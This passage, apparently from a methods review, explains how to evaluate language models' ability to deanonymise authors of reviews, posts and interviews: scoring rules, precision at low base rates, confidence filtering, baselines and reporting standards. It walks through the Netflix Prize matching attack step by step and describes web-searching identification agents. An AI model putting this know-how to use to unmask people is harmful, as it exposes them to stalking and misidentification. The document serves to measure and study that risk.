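Across all 12 configurations, 989 of the 1,716 responses named nobody. In 37% of those, the interviewee's name had appeared in the search results. In one case, the model put the real name in two of its eight queries, received eight pages that mentioned the person, and then returned an empty list. With the instruction, the share of all runs in which the name appeared in the results fell from 76.6% to 43.8%, so the instruction reduced searching for people as well as naming them, but naming fell much further.

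On the full set, the models successfully used the names in their results 91% of the time. If they had matched that rate here, they would have correctly named the interviewee in roughly another 340 responses, and average accuracy would have been about 41% instead of 21.6%. This estimate is rough because the 91% is probably too high.

Withholding the name doesn't always protect the person. Of the 989 responses without a name, 58% still gave some details about the interviewee, such as their occupation, employer or field of research. One gave enough detail about a researcher's post and institutions for a reader to find the researcher with a search engine. The other 42% were empty lists with no explanation, so the responses alone don't show whether the model had refused or found nothing.

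### Scoring the answer and the search record

Testers should score the final answer and the search record separately. For the answer, they should count right names, wrong names, descriptions without a name, refusals, "I don't know" answers, and blocks or technical errors. For the search record, they should note whether the target's name appeared in a query, in the results, or in neither. Together, these distinguish many cases that would look the same in a single score.

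| Final answer | Target's name in the search record? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | Yes | The model found or confirmed the name by searching |
| Right name | No | The model recalled the name from training |
| No name | Yes | The model withheld the name, or did not realise it was the right one |
| No name | No | The model stopped early, failed to find the person, or recalled the name and withheld it |

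The last row remains ambiguous because a model can recognise someone without searching. Running the same targets again without the privacy instruction helps to resolve this. If the model then names the person, it probably could have done so the first time. If it still names nobody, the first result is weak evidence that it withheld a name.

Which score matters more depends on who can see the search record. If users see only the final answer, withholding the name keeps it from them. If the product displays its searches or saves them in a log, anyone who reads them can learn the name. The search company also receives the queries, including any private details the model copied from the text.

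## How should guesses be scored?

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of accounts whose owners the model names correctly. Accuracy counts a wrong name the same as no name, although a wrong name can do far more harm. Suppose two systems each name the owners of 60 out of 100 accounts correctly. For the other 40, one system names nobody and the other names 40 unrelated people. Both score 60%, but the second system's wrong names could lead a stalker or an angry employer to pursue innocent people.

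When models fail to identify an account's owner, they often name the wrong person, which is more harmful than giving no name. Wen and Li examined the cases in which the right name appeared in the search results and the model still missed it. In 81.6% of them, the model named somebody else.

### Recall at a fixed precision

In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision, which is the share of findable targets that a system names correctly while keeping the proportion of wrong names below a set limit. To calculate it, the tester needs a confidence score for every name. The tester sorts the names from most to least confident and tracks the share that are right so far down the list. The tester then sets the cut-off at the lowest point where that share still meets the required precision, and counts everything below it as an abstention.

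Here is an invented test with 100 findable targets.

| Names kept | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most confident | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 40 most confident | 38 | 95% | 38% |
| 50 most confident | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| All 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |

This system's recall at 90% precision is 45%. A reader can compare that with another system's recall at the same precision, because both systems name one wrong person for every nine right ones. At 99% precision, they would name one wrong person for every 99 right ones.

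The required precision is an average over all the names kept, and the names just above the cut-off are less reliable than the rest. In the test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, lowering the requirement from 99% to 90% added about 90 right names and 55 wrong ones. Only about 62% of the added names were right, although the full set still met the 90% requirement. Someone willing to accept one wrong name only in exchange for at least nine right ones should have set a higher cut-off.

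The researchers could not adjust their web-searching agent in this way, because it gave either a name or an abstention for each target, with no cut-off to move. For the 338 Hacker News users, they report 226 correct names, 25 wrong names and 86 abstentions, which leaves one user unaccounted for. However that user is counted, recall is about 67% and precision about 90%. The test gives only this one pair of figures, so nobody knows how many users the agent would have correctly named at 99% precision.

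### Where the 68% comes from

The same paper's abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", compared with nearly zero for the best older method. The paper doesn't say which experiment produced the 68%, though three results come close to it.

| Experiment | Candidates | Recall at about 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, with a reduced pool | 1,000 | 68.3% |
| Reddit histories split by time | 10,000 | 67.3% |
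| Web-searching agent on Hacker News users | No list | 67% |

The agent is the least likely source, because the researchers didn't run the older method on that task. The Reddit experiment fits the comparison best, since it used the full dataset and the older method found 0.4%, but its result of 67.3% doesn't round to 68%. The LinkedIn figure does, but it comes from a side analysis with a small pool. If the 68% came from either of these two, it describes a system choosing from a list of at most 10,000 accounts that always included the right one, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that a model can identify a stranger on the open web.

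### When most targets cannot be found

Precision also depends on the base rate π, the share of targets that have a correct match to find. Lermen and colleagues show how, using three rates:

- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of findable targets to which the system gives a wrong name.
- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unfindable targets to which the system gives any name at all.

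Take *T* targets, of which π*T* are findable and (1 − π)*T* are not. The system gives π*T* × TPR right names. It gives π*T* × FMR wrong names to findable targets and (1 − π)*T* × FPIR to unfindable ones, since any name for an unfindable target is wrong. Precision is the number of right names divided by the number of all names, and *T* cancels out:

Precision(π) = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

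Suppose a system has a TPR of 0.50, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02. The table shows what happens when it attempts 10,000 accounts.

| π | Right names | Wrong names for findable targets | Wrong names for unfindable targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 180 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 198 | 20% |

The system behaves identically in all three rows. It names somebody for only one unfindable target in 50. But when 99% of targets are unfindable, these mistakes outnumber the right names by about four to one. To reach even 80% precision in the last row, with the other two rates unchanged, it could name somebody for at most about one unfindable target in 1,300.

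A test can't measure the FPIR if every target has a match, however many targets it includes. Testers need to include some targets that have no match and count how often the system names somebody anyway. With a fixed list of candidates, they can do this by leaving the right answer off the list. This is harder on the live web. Testers could write posts for invented people, but they would have to check that no real person fits the description.

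For the Reddit histories split by time, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 users whose later halves were not among the 10,000 candidates. They measured the three rates and used the formula to calculate recall at 90% precision for different values of π. They did this only for versions without the final ranking step, because that step compares targets with one another, so its results depend on the mix of targets. At π = 1, the better of these versions found 47.8% of users. Recall fell as matches became rarer but levelled off at about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

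That last result is much weaker than it looks. A single wrong name among the 5,000 unmatched users would be an FPIR of 0.02%, which is twice the assumed share of findable targets. Precision would then be at most a third, even if the system found everyone who could be found. So the 9% must come from a cut-off at which the system named none of the 5,000. But a system with a true FPIR of 0.06% would still make no mistakes on 5,000 users about one time in 20. With that FPIR and a recall of 9%, precision at π = 0.0001 would be about 1.5%.

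The test on 5,000 users can support the claim of 9% recall at 90% precision only if the base rate is about 6% or higher. To support the same claim at a base rate of one in 10,000, the researchers would have needed to test roughly three million unmatched users with no mistakes. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when the base rate, π, is small.

### Do the error rates carry over to real accounts?

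Wen and Li's results by occupation allow a rough check of Lermen and colleagues' claim that the rate of wrong guesses carries over to ordinary accounts. The models' high-confidence answers correctly identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. Of the high-confidence names the models gave, 90% were right for professors and 48% for actors. These figures imply about six wrong names per 100 interviews with professors and six or seven per 100 with actors.

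The rate of wrong guesses hardly changed between an easy group and a very hard one, which supports the claim. But a high-confidence guess at an actor's name was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This is also only one comparison, and the web-searching agent's wrong-guess rate varied more across its four groups.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who could be found, so it bears on the FMR. Real attacks on random accounts would depend mainly on the FPIR, and the Reddit experiment gives a reason to worry about that. The researchers ranked all 10,000 users by how closely their best candidate resembled them, and users who had a true match ranked barely higher than chance. If a system relied on resemblance alone, its confidence would therefore be nearly as high for people who weren't on the list as for people who were. Reasoning by a language model may help, but the researchers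 didn't report the FPIR for their LinkedIn system or their agent.

### The size of the candidate pool

A larger pool of accounts contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured how this affects recall by shrinking a pool of Hacker News accounts, always keeping the right one in it. The table gives recall at 90% precision. They estimated the last two rows from a straight line fitted to the measured values.

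| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (estimate) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (estimate) | 27.4% | 0% |

With reasoning, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The estimate of 45% for a million candidates is a reasonable guess, because that pool is only 11 times the size of the largest one measured. The estimate of 27% for 100 million is for a pool more than 1,000 times that size, and it depends heavily on which measurements are used to fit the line. Leaving out the two smallest pools, which are the least informative about large ones, raises the estimates to about 49% for a million and about 35% for 100 million.

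The line could also bend, because the reasoning stage receives only the 100 candidates that search ranks highest and can't recover anyone ranked lower. In a pool of a million, the right account must rank in the top 0.01% to reach that stage, compared with the top 0.1% in the existing pool. The effect also depends on who the extra candidates are. A million more programmers would cause much more confusion than a million people who post only about gardening.

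Results for one site don't show how quickly recall falls on another as the pool grows. On the split Reddit histories, the researchers fitted a line to pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and estimated 35% recall at a million. That implies a loss of roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase, nearly twice the loss on Hacker News. They call the 35% estimate coarse, with large margins of error.

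Both sets of estimates also assume that every target has a match, and the analysis of low base rates used only 10,000 candidates. A real attacker would often face a huge pool and a low base rate together. The two problems make each other worse, because a person with no match is more likely to have a convincing double in a larger pool, so the FPIR rises too.

### Using the model's own confidence

If a model rates its confidence in each guess, an attacker can discard weak guesses without knowing the right answers. Wen and Li asked for a confidence label with each name. In six of their search-enabled configurations, between 18% and 45% of all the names offered were right. Among names labelled "High" or "Very High", between 89% and 97% were right.

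Desai and colleagues asked for a numerical confidence instead. On the recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. Its confidence was at least 25% for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Keeping only those answers would preserve about four-fifths of its correct identifications.

A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Fable isn't well calibrated, because it understates its chances of being right. Its confidence is still a very good filter, since filtering only requires right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

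The same confidence cut-off can give very different precision for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 44% of the names it labelled "High" and 97% of those it labelled "Very High". In the six configurations where filtering worked well, the gap between the two labels was only 7 to 22 percentage points. A tester who accepted names labelled "High" or above from every model would make Gemini 3.1 Pro look unreliable, even though it would be one of the most precise at a cut-off of "Very High".

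Numerical confidence also isn't comparable between models. Fable gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence of the five models but performed very poorly on every kind of text. Testers therefore have to set a separate confidence cut-off for each model.

Testers should also report how many correct names pass the filter. Wen and Li define recall in one place as the share of interviews for which the model gives the right name, and in another as the share for which it gives any high-confidence name. The second is better called coverage. The two are close for a precise model, but GPT-5 Mini was imprecise at its lowest effort setting. Its coverage was 11.1%, and only 44.2% of its high-confidence names were right. If it gave at most one such name per interview,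 it correctly identified about 5% of interviewees.

### What counts as the right name

The rule for deciding whether an answer matches the true name can move a score by several points. On the conference reviews, Fable scored 50.1% when Desai and colleagues required an exact match and 55.4% when they also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or added middle names. The difference is about 800 reviews, and the researchers found few false matches when they inspected the results. The lenient rule is fairer here, since "J. Smith" on a paper about the right subject leads to the same person as "Jane Smith". Desai and colleagues used exact matching on their other datasets, so the rule explains part of the difference between Fable's scores on those and on the conference reviews.

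A lenient rule can also accept wrong names. Wen and Li listed acceptable forms of each name, including nicknames and initials, and accepted any answer with a Jaro–Winkler similarity of at least 0.80 to one of them. Jaro–Winkler measures how alike two spellings are, with extra weight on the opening letters. "John Stone" scores 0.88 against "John Smith", so it would count as correct. Few wrong guesses will resemble the right name so closely, so the effect on the totals is probably small. Testers can remove it by reading every match that isn't exact.

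When an answer contains several names, Wen and Li count it as a success for accuracy if any name is right, but they score each name separately for precision. Scoring names separately better shows the harm to bystanders. A report that counts any correct name as a success should at least state the average number of names per answer.

Texts with several authors raise a similar problem. Desai and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it named any co-author, and by that rule Fable succeeded on 46% of research papers. A paper with eight authors gives the model eight ways to be right, and the easiest to guess may be a well-known professor who wrote little of the text. The rule makes sense for finding out which research group a paper came from, but it overstates the model's success for an attacker who wants to know who wrote a particular paragraph.

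Excluding texts can change a score more than any of these rules. In the same study, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated. Claude Opus 5.5 named the reviewer of 15% of all the reviews, and of 28% of those left after the researchers removed the flagged ones. The 28% is a better measure of how well the model recognises human writing, but the 15% is closer to the risk for a reviewer picked at random, since some reviewers let a model write their reviews.

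### How many targets a test needs

Chance can move a result by several percentage points. If a test has *n* independent targets and the true success rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). A margin of five points therefore requires about 384 targets, and halving it requires four times as many, or about 1,540. The agent's 67% success rate on 338 Hacker News users has a margin of about five points either way. Its 27% success rate on 33 scientists is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 44%.

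The sample size for precision is the number of names the system gave. The agent named 251 Hacker News users, and Lermen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 86% to 93% for its precision. It named only 11 scientists, so its precision there could be from about 52% to 95%.

To be 95% confident that a system's precision is at least 99%, a tester needs about 300 names with no errors. A system with a true precision of 99% would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 names right in a row. With one error, the tester needs about 470 names.

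Published figures at 99% precision often rest on very few mistakes. In the test on Reddit film reviews, the low-effort system found 1.4% of 9,781 users, or about 137 people, at 99% precision. It could have made at most one wrong match, because a second would have taken precision below 99%. The LinkedIn test had only a handful of wrong matches, so its true precision could be about 98%.

The LinkedIn paper also suggests that such figures are unstable. Its main results give a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision, with an interval of 42% to 48%, but its analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same system and the same 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision, the two analyses differ by only one percentage point. The paper doesn't explain the gap at 99%, but a few confident mistakes could easily cause it by forcing a stricter cut-off. The printed interval seems to treat the cut-off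 as fixed, so it understates the uncertainty.

All these calculations assume the targets are independent. This fails when one person supplies many texts, because a model that recognises someone's writing will probably name them every time. If each person supplies *m* texts and the results for one person's texts have a correlation of ρ, then *n* texts count as only about *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 15,136 conference reviews came from 3,342 reviewers, or about 4.5 reviews each. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 5,500 independent reviews, which is still plenty.

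The problem is much more serious in Desai and colleagues' smaller set of 398 reviews by six people. Fable named the writer of 56% of them, and the simple formula gives a margin of error of five points. But Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four, so a different six people could have produced a very different score. To estimate the uncertainty properly, testers can repeatedly draw a random sample of people, with all their texts, and see how much the score varies. They can also report the share of people identified alongside the share of texts. Fable named the writer of 31% of Reddit comments, but it correctly named only 26% of the 860 users at least once.

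Testers comparing two models should run both on the same targets and count the targets that only one model identified. Suppose model X correctly names 200 of 400 account owners and model Y names 180. Each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the difference looks like it could be chance. But if X alone succeeded on 25 targets and Y alone on five, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000. If the counts were 110 and 90, the probability would be about 18%. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a report needs to include the number of targets that only one model identified.

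A paired comparison can reverse a result. With more reasoning effort, Fable's accuracy on very familiar Reddit users rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, but Desai and colleagues' paired figure shows a fall of 1.4 points. This is probably because Fable sometimes gave no answer, so the two percentages cover slightly different sets of comments, while the paired figure uses only comments answered at both settings. Across all users who were at least slightly familiar to Fable, accuracy rose by 11.2 points in the paired comparison, with an interval of 6.2 to 16.4, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

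## What should the model be compared with?

A high success rate doesn't show how much the model contributed, because the targets may have been easy for any method. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 eight film ratings with small errors added and asked which of 1,000 Netflix users they came from. GPT-5 was right 99.0% of the time, but a matching algorithm from 2008 was right 98.8% of the time on the same data. Testers therefore need a *baseline*, the score that a simpler method gets on the same targets, to separate what the model adds from what the data, the search engine or an older method would have provided without it.

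### Guessing and simple search

The simplest baseline is chance, which testers have to calculate for the exact scoring rule. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) gave models the abstract of one research paper and asked which of 49 others had the same author. Nine of the 49 did, so a random first guess was right 18.4% of the time, and five random guesses included at least one correct answer 65.5% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70% or 73% by the five-guess rule, depending on the prompt, which is barely better than guessing.

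They also compared the models with a search that ranked the papers by similarity of meaning. The table gives the share of first guesses that were right.

| Method | First guess right |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 18.4% |
| Similarity search alone | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.0% or 30.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 53.3% or 70.0% |

The lower figure for each model comes from a prompt that told it to ignore topic and focus on style. GPT-4-turbo's result is very impressive compared with chance, but much less so compared with the search. The models' figures rest on only ten groups of authors, so a lead of seven points could easily be luck. In a larger pool of 200 papers, the search alone fell to 10%, but the model Kimi reached 50% by choosing from the 50 papers the search ranked highest. GPT-3.5-turbo got 2% from the same kind of shortlist, so adding a model can also make the result worse.

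These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still worth copying. For an agent that searches the web, a tester could write a short program that pastes phrases from each text into the same search service and answers with the person whose name comes up most often. This test would keep the search and remove the model, the reverse of what Wen and Li did.

Lermen and colleagues used a similarity search as their baseline, but it also relied on language models for its summaries and embeddings. The jump from 4.4% to 45.1% on LinkedIn profiles therefore understates what language models added overall.

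Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could name a paper's author from knowing who works on the subject. They took 34 recent papers and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers, one early in their career and one senior, who worked on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it succeeded on 76%. Knowledge of the field alone could therefore have produced much of that 76%, although the baseline had the advantage of giving two names. The remaining gap is only eight papers, and it doesn't measure recognition of style alone, because the full text also contains more detail about the subject.

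### How the Netflix Prize attack works

The best-known older algorithm is from *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008). Netflix had released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. The researchers matched these to public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users. The algorithm has three steps.

1. The attacker collects a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates.
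2. A program compares these with every record in the dataset. A record gains points for each film it shares with the target, provided the rating and date are close enough. Rare films earn more points than popular ones.
3. The program compares the best record with the second best. It gives an answer only if the best is well ahead.

Suppose each matching film adds 1 ÷ ln(*n*) points to a record's score, where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A blockbuster with 100,000 ratings adds 0.09, a well-known film with 10,000 adds 0.11, and an obscure documentary with 50 adds 0.26. A record that matches all three films scores about 0.45, while one that matches only the two popular films scores 0.20. The gap is large, so the program names the first record. Without the documentary, many records would tie at 0.20, and the program should abstain.

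The method tolerates mistakes, because one wrong date lowers the true record's score without ruling that record out. But it needs data that a program can compare item by item.

### Three adaptations that found almost nobody

Lermen and colleagues adapted the attack to each of their matching tests by choosing a substitute for the films. The table compares the adapted attack with their best language-model system at 99% precision.

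| Test | What replaced the Netflix ratings | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and job roles | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | Film titles with estimated ratings and dates | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit histories split by time | The list of forums each person posted in | 0.2% | 38.4% |

For LinkedIn, the method divided the total weight of the attributes two profiles shared by the total weight of all the attributes either profile had. This probably hurts the method on Hacker News, where a talkative user may mention dozens of languages and companies. Each one that isn't on the right LinkedIn profile lowers the score, even if the account also mentions everything that is.

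The original rule treated a rating and date as either close enough or not. In the version used for the film forums, the credit for a shared film shrinks gradually as the ratings and dates move apart. If they differ by one point and 40 days, the film counts for 37% of its full weight. The change makes sense because a language model had to estimate most of the ratings from what people wrote.

### Is this a fair opponent?

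These results are good evidence that an attacker in 2008 could not have carried out the same attacks by comparing lists of attributes. They are weaker evidence of how much a language model's reasoning adds, because the two methods mostly had different information. The older method used 332 possible attributes, while the language models used a biography, which might mention an unusual hobby or a thesis topic. For the split Reddit histories, the older method used the names of forums and none of the comments.

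The film test comes closest to a fair comparison. According to the paper, both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates. But the paper's illustration of the reasoning stage, which uses invented profiles, shows a model comparing remarks about an actor and a rooftop scene. If the real profiles contained such remarks, the model had extra evidence in this test too. The two halves of most users' data also had so few films in common that the older method had little to match.

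The older method's cautious third step can't explain its near-zero result in the LinkedIn test, because the right account came first in the ranking for only 5.1% of users. Even perfect decisions about which matches to trust could not have raised the method's recall above that.

A fairer baseline would use the same text as the model. Ordinary keyword ranking gives a high score to documents that share rare words, which applies the Netflix idea to words instead of films. It needs no language model and could run on the raw posts. If it found 20% of the LinkedIn users at 99% precision, the language models would still do much better, but the claim that older methods find almost nobody would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues don't report such a test.

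### Would stylometry do better?

*Stylometry* identifies authors by measurable habits of style, such as sentence structure and how often they use common words like "of" and "while". It requires known writing by each candidate, so it could not be used for Desai and colleagues' task, which gives the model no candidate list. It would also work poorly on LinkedIn, where people write little and in the language of a CV.

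The split Reddit histories suit stylometry much better, since each half contains at least 100 comments written for the same site. Lermen and colleagues' system reduces each half to a list of personal traits, which discards most of the style. A stylometric program could therefore find some people their system misses, and it should do better than a list of forums. Lermen and colleagues leave combining style and content to future work. They also note that a long-running series of stylometry competitions has used collections of around 100 authors, so success there wouldn't guarantee success among 10,000.

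How much an author's style reveals seems to depend on the kind of text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, then asked two models who wrote them. On the private reviews by six people, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Rewriting can also blur small details of content, so these drops may overstate the role of style. A tester working with reviews should still treat stylometry as a serious baseline.

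*AIDBench* included a test in which subject matter was misleading. Models saw pairs of newspaper articles, with different topics if one author wrote both and the same topic if two authors did. When a quarter of the pairs had a single author, always answering "same author" would have given a precision of 25%. GPT-4-turbo reached 45.5%, and two of the other four models fell below 25%. Newer models may do far better. Testers who want to know whether a model recognises style should use pairs like these and also run a stylometric program on them.

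### Baselines need tuning too

Ko and colleagues used the Netflix data for which Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed their attack. They drew three pools of 1,000 users. For each target they took between two and eight ratings, changed each rating by one star half the time, and moved each date by up to 21 days in either direction. They told GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 in plain language to compare films, ratings and dates. The models could run code but not search the web.

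The older method counts two dates as a match if they fall within a set number of days of each other. The researchers tried limits of 14 and 21 days.

| Known ratings | Older method, 14 days | Older method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

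With four or more ratings, every method does well and the model adds little except convenience. The last row is more interesting, and the paper's abstract compares GPT-5's 79.2% with the older method's 56.0%. The older method got that score with a 14-day setting, although the researchers had moved the dates by up to 21 days. If every shift was equally likely, about a third of the dates fell outside the 14-day limit, and both dates fell inside it for only about 44% of targets. With the 21-day setting, GPT-5's lead shrinks from 23 points to 19.

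That is still a large lead, but one setting accounted for nearly a fifth of it, and the older method has other settings. It normally gives no answer when the best record isn't well ahead of the second. If it did so here, each abstention counted as a failure, and letting it guess might have raised its score. However, a real attacker wouldn't know how much noise the data contained, so a tester who chooses 21 days on that basis gives the older method some help.

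Claude 4.5's 53.3% is harder to interpret because its results varied by about 19 points either way across the three pools, so it may be better or worse than the older method. Ko and colleagues found that when Claude 4.5 failed, it often hadn't chosen between several plausible users, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose.

Testers should tune the baseline on the same group of people as the model, and report how long they spent on each.

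### Minutes against hours

Lermen and colleagues write that their agents do in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. The agents' speed is easy to believe, since even the slowest of Wen and Li's five best configurations averaged under five minutes per interview. The human time is an estimate, because Lermen and colleagues did not time anybody. The main experiments by Wen and Li, Ko and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues also did not time people trying to identify the same targets as the model.

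The estimate is plausible for a difficult target, but a person might identify the founder of a small company in five minutes and might never identify someone who mentions only a city and a common job. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave a web-searching Gemini agent 40 search histories from logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and confirmed 10 of the agent's identifications by hand. Without human attempts at the same 40, we can't tell whether an experienced reporter would have identified more or fewer than 10 people.

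The comparison should also include the time spent checking the agent's answers. Suppose an agent spends four minutes on each of 100 accounts and names 50 people, of whom 45 are right. If an investigator needs 20 minutes to check each name, checking takes 1,000 minutes, or about 22 minutes of human work per confirmed identification. That could still be much faster than searching by hand, but counting only the agent's running time would make the advantage look far greater.

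A proper trial would need volunteers whose names a third party holds, as would a direct test on people who hide their identity. The volunteers would have to agree to let both a model and human strangers investigate them. The investigators would have to promise confidentiality and contact nobody, because the friends and colleagues who appear in the posts have not consented.

The human investigators and the model should start with the same text and use the same search service, with the same pages blocked. Investigators working without the model should have AI-written summaries switched off in their search results. Some of these investigators should be professionals, such as journalists or fraud investigators, and all should practise on other accounts first. A second group, without training, would show what an ordinary stalker could manage. A third group should work with the model, since a real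 attacker would probably do the same.

Everyone should have a time limit, say two hours per account, and be allowed to give no name. Testers should record when each answer arrives and report the share of accounts correctly identified after 10 minutes, 30 minutes and so on. Averaging the time over only the successes would make people look too fast, because it leaves out the accounts they spent two hours on without finding a name. Several investigators should try each account, since one may happen to know the target's profession or home town.

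With 100 accounts and three trained investigators on each, the part of the trial in which people work alone could take 600 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $30,000, whereas 100 attempts by an agent like the one used by Lermen and colleagues would cost at most $400. A trial with 30 accounts would cost $9,000 and could still show whether people usually need minutes or hours, but it would give only a rough idea of how many accounts they can identify.

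## What must a report state so that two tests can be compared?

The surest way to compare two tests is to run the same models on both, but this requires sharing targets and software that could also help a stalker. The main teams of 2026 therefore all withheld some material, which limits how much an outsider can check.

### What each team released

Lermen and colleagues released neither their code nor their datasets. They argue that real people's profiles should not become research materials, even though these profiles were public when the team collected them. They published their rules for stripping identifiers, the formulas for the older method, the filters they used to choose Reddit users, and two of the prompts that turned comments into profiles. Another team could use public archives of Reddit comments to build a similar test on histories split by time. Nobody else could rebuild the web-searching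 agent, so readers cannot check the 67% result on Hacker News.

Wen and Li withhold their interviews and the names behind them, but they printed the eight interview questions, the instructions for writing the interviews and the rules for marking names. They write in the main text that realism took priority over including every fact about a person, but their instructions also tell the model to work in as many facts as it can without spoiling the conversation. The interviews may therefore contain more clues than real ones would. An outsider could write new interviews from these instructions, but couldn't check the published scores until the hosted service that the researchers are designing is available.

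In Desai and colleagues' study of conference reviews, one author had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had approval to study its records. He ran every experiment on the reviews himself, and his co-authors never saw them. The model companies received the text of each review without the reviewer's name, and the scoring took place on local machines. These precautions protect the reviewers well, but they also prevented his co-authors from checking the 55% result against the reviews. According to the paper, its prompts are in a public repository, so the chair of another conference could repeat the test on that conference's records.

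Ko and colleagues were able to be more open about their tables because the people in them are invented. Their paper links to a public code page and says that the release includes the prompts and testing software for the Netflix experiment. For one set of 20 cases, the paper reports eight matches for the model o4-mini in one place and ten in another. Anyone with the tables could help settle this discrepancy by rerunning the cases. Readers can't rerun the test behind the two different recall figures that Lermen and colleagues give at 99% precision.

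Ko and colleagues' identifications of real people are much harder for outsiders to check. In one study, they gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. The agent named one person, and only the group could confirm that the name was right.

A report can reasonably withhold material that would save an attacker a lot of work, such as a carefully tuned agent. Withholding a simple prompt makes less sense because, as Desai and colleagues point out, anyone can paste a text into a chat window and ask who wrote it. Most of what readers need to compare tests, such as the effort setting or the number of wrong names, would help an attacker very little.

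### Ethics approval and warnings

Ethics boards, which decide whether research involving people may go ahead, approved all four teams' work, but the approvals covered different things. Wen and Li's board classed their work as exempt, a category for low-risk research that doesn't need full review. Ko and colleagues had approval for research on existing data, and Desai and colleagues had approval to analyse confidential reviews. Lermen and colleagues say only that the ethics board of their university, ETH Zurich, approved the study. A report should state what the board approved and whether the people in the data had consented, though approval isn't evidence that the results are correct.

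Researchers who identify people in a published dataset should also warn its publisher, who may be able to withdraw the data or alert the participants. Wen and Li told Anthropic about the matches they had found in its interviews. Lermen and colleagues mention no such warning in their ethics statement, although one of them works at Anthropic.

Desai and colleagues informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publication because these companies could make their models refuse requests to deanonymise accounts more often. If a company does this, a later test of the same model may produce a lower score even though the model is just as capable. Reports should therefore give the date of any warning to the company as well as the date of the test.

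### Which results can be compared?

The table shows how the main tests were set up.

| Test | Task | Source of answers | Web access | Effort setting | Guess or abstain | Candidates | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, agent | Name an account's owner | Link in the owner's bio | Live search | Withheld | May abstain | No list | 338 accounts |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn | Find a known person's account | Link in the owner's bio | None | Low and high | May abstain | About 89,000 | 987 people |
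| Lermen and colleagues, films | Match two halves of a history | One account, split by forum | None | Low and high | May abstain | 9,781 | 9,781 users |
| Lermen and colleagues, time | Match two halves of a history | One account, split by date | None | Not varied | May abstain | 10,000 | 5,000 users |
| Wen and Li | Name an interviewee | Real people's web pages | Live search, plus some runs without | Varies by model | May abstain | No list | 822 interviews |
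| Desai and colleagues, reviews | Name a reviewer | Conference records | None | Developer's default | Asked to guess | No list | 15,136 reviews |
| Desai and colleagues, comments | Give a username | Username on the comment | None | Developer's default | Asked to guess | No list | 1,258 comments |
| Ko and colleagues, invented tables | Match a person across two tables | Invented records | None | Not stated | May abstain | 10 in each table | 20 cases per condition |
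| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | Match ratings to a user | The user's own ratings | None | Not stated | May abstain | 1,000 | Number of targets not stated |

Comparisons are safest within one study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Wen and Li's runs with and without search are a good example, as are Ko and colleagues' three requests about the same tables.

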